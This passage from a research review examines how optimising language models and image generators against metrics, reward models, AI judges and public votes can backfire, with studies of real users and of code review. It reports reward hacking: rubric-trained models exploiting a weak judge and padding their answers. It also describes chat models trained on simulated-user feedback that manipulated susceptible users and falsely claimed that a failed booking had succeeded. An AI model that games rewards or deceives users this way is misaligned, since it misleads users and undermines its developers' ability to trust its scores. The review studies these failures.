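| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation of the references | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Original developer's chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models nearly as much as training with the reward model. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. But training the models to imitate the references for the same number of steps worked about as well on Llama and better on both Qwen models, so the gains may be due more to the references than to the metric.

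An appendix reports a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with BERTScore as the reward. With 1,000 prompts and five references for each, the model scored 44.2, about ten points above the starting model. Training with BLEU and the same references also gave 44.2, and training with a reward model on the same prompts gave 44.1. By the AI judge's scores, BERTScore worked about as well as the other two rewards in this setting, but no human compared the BERTScore-trained model's answers with any others.

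Two raters, both co-authors, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the same model, without knowing which version had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The reward-model version won outright in the remaining 32.5% and 47.5%. Because the BLEU figures include ties, the second rater may have preferred the reward-model version overall.

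This test only weakly supports the claim that BLEU is roughly as good a reward as that reward model, because the sample was small and the raters often disagreed. It can't show whether either kind of training made people like the model more, because the raters did not see the starting model's answers.

Training also changed the models in ways that the metric did not directly reward. After BLEU training, the 3-billion-parameter model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight habit the Qwen models already had. The reward-model version began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". The researchers removed such openings before the human comparison, which made the models harder to recognise but also hid text that users would have seen.

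### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues also trained copies of their models only to imitate the references. The judge's scores fell to 2.57 for the smaller model and 2.59 for the larger. But imitation raised the average of every model that Chang and colleagues trained. Since imitation had opposite effects in the two studies even without BERTScore, their disagreement probably has more to do with the models and references than with the metric.

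The starting models differed in how much room they had to improve. Chang and colleagues started mostly from base models, and even after BLEU training these scored below the versions their developers had trained for chat. Li and colleagues started from chat versions, which may already have given better answers than many of the references. Training such a model to resemble weaker answers would probably make it worse. Neither study tested this by applying the same BERTScore training to both the base and chat versions of one model.

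Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, provide indirect evidence that a chat model can still gain from references. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for covering the key terms and matching the style of references written by GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. Qwen's average score over five benchmarks rose from 29.3 to 36.4. Their reward was not BERTScore, so the result doesn't show how well training with BERTScore would have worked with the same references.

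Chang and colleagues tested the effect of references, though with BLEU. With 1,000 prompts, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 using the original references but only 34.6 using Gemini's, almost the same as the starting model's 34.3. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 during training. Poor or unsuitable references can therefore cancel the benefit of training. No one has tested whether better references would have improved the models that Li and colleagues trained on BERTScore.

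The choice of prompts also matters. When Chang and colleagues trained on prompts where the starting model already had high BLEU scores, the average fell slightly, to 33.4. Randomly chosen prompts gave 40.7 and the hardest ones 45.3. Li and colleagues did not select prompts by difficulty, so they may have missed some improvement. But random prompts still helped in the BLEU experiment, so prompt selection alone is unlikely to explain why Li and colleagues' models got worse.

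Jiang and colleagues also trained base models on BLEU with randomly chosen prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose from 11.6 to 31.6, but imitation on the same 10,000 prompts reached 36.3 and training with a reward model reached 37.3. BLEU again improved a base model, but did not come as close to the alternatives as in Chang and colleagues' experiments. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a Llama model trained with a reward model beat the BLEU-trained Llama from *BLEUBERI* by roughly 13 points on chat and creative writing. The two models had different training recipes, so the reward may account for only part of that gap.

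Several differences in training settings remain untested. Li and colleagues used groups of four answers, while Chang and colleagues used groups of eight, which give a more reliable average. Chang and colleagues also used BERTScore to compare each answer with five references, so an answer could differ in approach from one reference and still resemble another. They tested BERTScore only on a 7-billion-parameter model. The sharp decline in Li and colleagues' study was in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the 3-billion-parameter model declined much less, so size may matter too.

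A model's initial score may not predict how quickly it will improve under reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two starting versions with the same initial rating in comparisons with other models. Under identical reinforcement learning, one improved much faster. For that version, the developers had rewritten the reasoning examples used in earlier training to be more concise and less formulaic.

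Better agreement with users' choices did not reliably predict better training results either. In the Chatbot Arena test, BLEU combined with a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone. When used as a reward, however, the combination scored 43.9, slightly below each one alone. Chang and colleagues also tested references from five language models, comparing how well each set agreed with users' choices and how well training on it worked. The correlation was 0.34, which they call moderately strong, but with only five models it is weak evidence of any relationship.

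### Rewards that count keywords or compare whole texts

Small changes to a reference-based reward can make it much easier to exploit. The reward that Jiang and colleagues used for key terms depends on their order and frequency, so repeating terms or adding them in the wrong place can lower the score. When they instead rewarded the percentage of key terms that appeared anywhere in the answer, the 3-billion-parameter base model averaged 17.8 instead of 31.1. The model had learned to write very long answers that happened to include more of the terms. It averaged 18.1 with no content reward at all, so rewarding the percentage did not help. The recall version of BERTScore has a similar weakness.

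Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, had more success with embeddings. They trained a model to explain answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, using tutors' explanations as references. Unlike BERTScore, their reward compared one vector for the whole explanation with one for the reference. It also gave points for choosing the correct answer and following the required format.

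Three AI judges compared the resulting explanations in pairs. The model trained with the embedding reward had a rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for the one trained with ROUGE-L and 1485 for the model before reinforcement learning. Its lead over the ROUGE-L model means it would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. Each exam question has one correct answer and the tutors' explanations were specific to it, so these references probably constrained good explanations more than they would for most chat requests. No students rated the explanations, and it is unclear whether they would have learned more from the higher-rated ones.

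*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore F1 as one of four rewards to train a model that plays characters from videos. The method standardises each reward within each group of responses before adding the rewards together. Otherwise, BERTScore's narrow range could leave it with almost no influence on the total.

### Reconstructed texts that improved as BERTScore fell

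Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report the most recent negative result in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the numbers a language model computed while processing it. Poor references cannot explain the result, because the aim is to recover the exact content of the original text, which is therefore the ideal reference.

Zhao and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. The model wrote eight reconstructions, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. To test the results, another language model answered questions about each text's gist and details using only the reconstruction, and an AI judge checked its answers against the original. The researchers compared BERTScore as the reward with rewards based on these two tests.

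| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore did not raise BERTScore, so the result is not a case of overoptimisation. The model had already learned to imitate the original texts word by word, which may have left little similarity to gain. The other two rewards improved gist and detail but lowered BERTScore considerably. Some of that improvement may be metric interference, because the same AI judge supplied the rewards and the final scores.

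*Multi-Reward Hacking* defines a proxy and a target as a "hackable" pair if, among the models under consideration, one scores higher on the proxy and another scores higher on the target. By this definition, BERTScore is a hackable proxy for the gist score here, even though training on BERTScore did no noticeable harm. A developer who chose among these four models by BERTScore would have kept the pre-DPO model and rejected the two whose reconstructions preserved the most content.

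## Reward models, AI judges and public votes as the score

Public votes measure people's approval, and reward models and AI judges are meant to predict it. These scores are closer to user satisfaction than similarity to a reference is, and training on them has greatly improved models. But each score reflects only certain people's choices between certain outputs, and developers can overoptimise any of them.

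### Selecting summaries by ROUGE and by a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two summaries the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is:

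P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred.

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this reward with reinforcement learning to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a larger model that had only imitated human summaries. The summaries from reinforcement learning were also longer, which explains about a third of their advantage among models with 6.7 billion parameters.

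Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n selection to compare ROUGE with three reward models. An imitation-only model wrote *n* summaries of a post, with *n* up to 2,048, and labellers judged the one each metric scored highest. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller *n* and a much lower level of quality than selecting by a reward model, and after that it made the summaries worse much faster. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-only models but only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, no better than guessing. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback.

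The reward model also failed under enough optimisation. The researchers used an earlier version of it to train a series of models, each with a weaker penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, although the predicted preference kept rising. One overoptimised model summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by a plea for help. It turned a post about learning gymnastics into a complaint in much the same words.

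A milder fault remained in the final reward models, which tended to undervalue improvements that shortened a summary. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model preferred the improved version about as often as people did. But it preferred shorter improved versions less than two-thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for people.

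### The rise and fall of quality as a curve

Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised outputs for a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score.

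Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, and let *R* be the average gold score, with the starting model's average set to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at the start, and β is how strongly further optimisation cuts into the gain. For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from the number of candidates:

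KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, with a gold score of 0.8 and a divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

| Candidates (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
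| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The proxy's score would rise with every row of the table. The curve is flat near the top, so a developer who stopped at 16 candidates would get 90% of the possible gain with about a ninth of the computation.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β*d*. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a *d* of about 4.5, where the divergence is 20 and the gold score is 0.90. Reinforcement learning generally moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection did for the same gain, so a safe limit on divergence for one method is little help in setting a limit for the other.

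The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers caution that this may depend on the training settings.

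The reinforcement learning formula also suggests how much fresh feedback might help. Suppose developers divide training into *k* rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances from round to round add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. In the example above, four rounds would add about 1.2 to the original 0.90. The researchers did not test either assumption, so the actual benefit could be much smaller.

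The gold model stands in for human judges, and its scores can be strange. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge. If the proxies learned some of the gold model's mistakes, the curves understate how much people's opinions would fall.

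Leaving out the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, which train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

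### Rewards based on written rubrics

Many newer training methods use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for a particular question. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last earns 4/6, or 0.67. A rubric is easier to inspect than a single score from a reward model, but it is still a proxy.

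In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. They trained some versions with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and others with a much more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

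The researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which the model had started to earn credit since the previous check were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

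A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

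Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain. It is easy to list the facts and disclaimers an answer needs, but hard to list every way it could ramble or mislead.

No human raters compared the overall quality of the answers, and the researchers trained each version only once. But AI judges tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the starting model's shorter ones is fairly convincing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models that pad their answers to satisfy completeness criteria.

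Some remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model isn't always optimising for the same rubric. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't supply requirements that are missing from the full rubric.

### What AI judges tend to favour

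An AI judge's preference for long answers can mislead a developer even without a rubric, as it did with the 710-word answers that GPT-4 rated highly and people disliked. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that models of people's preferences also favour formatting such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. In the paper's experiments, biased examples created a significant bias of this kind even when they made up less than 1% of the training data.

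These preferences can outweigh accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations but not those of crowd workers, so human ratings aren't always a good way to correct an AI judge.

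AI judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found signs that some models rated their own answers more favourably than people did, but they had too little data to be sure. A developer who uses one model both to write training examples and to judge the results should check the results with a judge from another family. A second judge won't correct for biases that all the families share, such as a preference for longer answers.

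Length-adjusted scoring is meant to correct for AI judges' preference for longer answers. In the benchmark AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. Its length-adjusted version estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Models that win mainly by writing more move down the ranking. The adjustment also brings the ranking closer to public votes, although those votes are also biased toward longer answers.

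### How public votes become a rating

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known ranking based on public votes. It had collected more than five million votes by February 2026. Each vote records only which of two answers someone preferred on one occasion, or a tie.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the reward model's formula above. Each model has a strength θ, and the probability that model A beats model B is:

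P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each difference in strength is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so A is 0.81 stronger than C and should beat it 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. Ranking models by these strengths is fairer than ranking them by raw win rate, because some models face stronger opponents. But a single strength per model can't show that a model is excellent for programmers but poor for poets.

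The site then rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings. By the usual chess convention, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning and a 10-point lead about 51%. Arena publishes each model's rank along with the range of ranks consistent with the uncertainty in the ratings.

### The dispute over private testing

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and argued that this private testing had distorted the ranking, because a company could test many versions and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025.

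This is best-of-n selection with whole models as the candidates, so luck probably inflates the winner's rating. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. The two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. With that much uncertainty, the selection formula implies that the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

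The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although another passage in the paper gives 100 points for ten versions. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the inflation disappears as people vote on the released model.

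The answer depends on how many votes each version gets and how much the versions really differ. More votes remove the part that is due to luck, but not the real differences in how much voters like each version. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true if the company's users want what the voters want. But if voters are overly impressed by long or cheerful answers, testing 27 versions will help the company find the one that gives the longest and most cheerful answers.

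Private testing also gives companies more prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. But ArenaHard uses an AI judge on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so, as Arena objected, the result doesn't show how many more public votes the model would have won.

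Some of the dispute is about definitions. Arena rejected a figure of just under 9% for open models' share of the site and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

The sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response skipped the most important point, that hidden scores encourage companies to cherry-pick.

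Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Its April 2026 policy also requires a company that wants an early score to commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time.

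### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put that version second in a public-vote ranking, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison (2025) soon noted that this was not the model Meta had released. He quotes a statement from the ranking's operators, who said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators also published more than 2,000 of the version's comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the released model entered the ranking, it came 32nd.

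The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style may not account for the whole fall from second place. Still, a developer who chose Maverick because of its rating would have received a model that voters liked much less.

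### Adjusting votes for style

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a way to separate a model's strength from its style. They added the difference in length between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model, along with differences in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length alone, the probability becomes:

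P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γz))

Here *z* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and γ is the effect of length, which the program estimates from the votes. Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200. Then *z* is 400/800 = 0.5, and if γ is 0.5, A will win 56% of the votes. The ordinary method would rate A as stronger, while the adjusted method would attribute A's lead to length.

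After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added tone and emojis to the analysis. The coefficient was 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.004 for emojis, so emojis made almost no difference after adjusting for length and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

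These figures come from ordinary votes, not from an experiment that changed only the style of an answer. An answer may be longer because it includes a step the user needed, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

Anything that isn't on the list of style features still counts towards a model's strength. Speed is one example, and Scale AI's rival ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also adjusts for loading time. Confident errors are harder to deal with. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them and complained that voters preferred impressive answers to correct ones. Surge AI sells data from human raters, so it has an interest in criticising free public votes, and its figure doesn't separate mistaken votes from differences in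 taste. But voters who don't know the answer to a question can't reliably penalise a wrong one, even when the ranking adjusts for length.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

Developers can also train a model directly on feedback from its users, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This brings a further risk, because the model talks to the same people who score it and can raise its score either by helping them more or by influencing their judgment.

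In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on feedback from simulated users. These users were played by language models and wanted emotional support, help with a booking or other advice. Some of the chat models learned to encourage harmful habits or to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When only a small minority of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and treated the others normally. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

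The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful examples before training, which helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real users may be harder to fool than simulated ones, or may complain when they discover that a booking doesn't exist. But if they give their rating before they find out, the false reassurance still earns a good score.

### Image generators trained on preference scores

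Image generators can go wrong in similar ways. Developers train a preference model on people's choices between pictures, then train the generator to raise the predicted preference. At first the pictures often look better and match the prompt more closely. With too much training, the score keeps rising, but the pictures start to share the same glossy finish, strong colours and composition. A user may like one of these pictures but will notice how similar they are after asking for ten. A score for individual pictures can't detect this loss of variety. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes a different failure. The researchers rewarded a generator for drawing the right number of animals, as judged by another model, and the generator learned to draw text that looked roughly like the number instead.

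## Studies of people using the models

Arena's voters ask their own questions, but they usually vote before acting on either answer. To find out whether an answer helped, researchers have to watch people use a model for a task and check how the task turned out. Such studies can test whether higher-scoring models bring people better results, and whether people who are pleased with a model are better off for using it.

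Early studies found that scores were informative but could mislead. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee et al., 2022) had people use four language models for tasks such as crosswords and summarising. Better performance by the model alone did not always mean better results with a person. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar et al., 2024) gave more than 200 programmers help from models of different strengths. Models with higher benchmark scores made the programmers more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the scores.

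### Medical advice lost in conversation

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,298 members of the public in Britain. Participants read a description of a medical problem, named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or any source they liked. They also gave the same descriptions to the models directly.

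| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Participants often left out relevant symptoms. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants named one in their final answer far less often, so many of them read a correct suggestion without recognising it. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

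Nobody had optimised these models for the ten scenarios, so this gap is not a Goodhart effect. The score measured what a model can do with a complete description of a scenario. On the first measure, a perfect model tested alone would have scored only five points higher, whereas scores fell by about 60 points in conversation. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict the failures of real ones, which is a reason for caution about any test with simulated users.

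Newer models may be better at asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, but their higher scores on medical exams don't measure this, because exam questions already include the symptoms.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge

Programming offers a cleaner comparison, because open-source projects already have maintainers who review each proposed change and either merge it into the official code or send it back. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 such projects, uses automated tests instead of maintainer review.

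The research organisation METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

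The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted has an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

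The models' adjusted rates may be slightly too low. METR acknowledges that some maintainers may have recognised the old human changes. If that made them more lenient, the 68% used in the adjustment is too high.

Many of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code or did not fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude 4 Opus, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share that maintainers would merge barely improved. Much of the progress consisted of changes that had previously failed the tests and now worked but were badly written.

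METR's results don't establish why the test scores differ from the maintainers' judgements. The tests never measured style, so some of the difference must have been there from the start. If optimising for tests had widened the difference, it should have grown as models improved. It did grow by about 10 points a year, but that estimate is very uncertain, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

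OpenAI points out that tests taken from open-source projects can also reject good solutions, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. METR looked for such cases among the failed changes and found only one in 27 problems, but this sample is too small to rule out a noticeably higher rate.

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. METR suspects that better prompting or feedback would fix many of the rejected changes. The 24-point gap is a reason not to read a test score as the share of work a model can finish, but it would probably be smaller for a user willing to ask for revisions.

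### Turning the maintainers' standard into a benchmark

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' judgment into an automatic score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version with 150 tasks from 36 projects. The projects' maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a change. Some requirements are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Any other change is scored by the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

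One task required a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainers had made this problem grounds for blocking a change.

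Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers. It also puts more weight on requirements not stated in the prompt, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs. Every model's score fell, but by very different amounts.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
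| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 placed third on the earlier version, less than five points behind the leader, and sixth on the new one, more than 21 points behind. It may be weaker on large tasks, or its training may have particularly suited the older kind of task, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

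In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Fable 5.2's score as 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. The score is the average share of points earned, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change that clears every blocker earns at most full marks, so at least 49.1% of the changes must have cleared them all. If those changes earned 80% of the available points on average, about 61% of all changes cleared every blocker.

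FrontierCode uses tests to check whether a model's code works and an AI judge to grade qualities such as readability. No maintainer reads the code, so the benchmark is still a proxy, and a model trained on it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Cognition tried to find such weaknesses in advance by having each task's writer attempt to pass it with a deliberately bad solution. The writer also had to produce a good solution that differed from the reference, to check that the criteria would accept it.

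FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found subtle flaws in the merged code. The maintainers in METR's study were similarly demanding and rejected almost a third of previously merged changes. FrontierCode can't show whether the gap METR measured has shrunk since 2025, because its tasks are different and harder.

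Outside programming, Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results by the standard for a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard for employees. The tasks all came from one organisation, but the results suggest that the newest models can lead on benchmarks and still produce work that the people who need it would not accept.

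### Developers who felt faster and were slower

People's opinion of a tool can also be wrong, even after weeks of using it for their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

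Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. At these rates, a developer would take about 71 minutes with AI on a task that takes an hour without it, but would believe it had taken 48.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long tasks actually took, both with AI and without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

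Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. If so, they could reasonably like the tool even though it slowed them down, and measuring only speed would understate its benefit. But if a company had asked them whether AI made them faster, they would have confidently given the wrong answer. Mozannar and colleagues had already found that programmers' preferences among AI assistants did not correlate with how well the programmers performed when using them.

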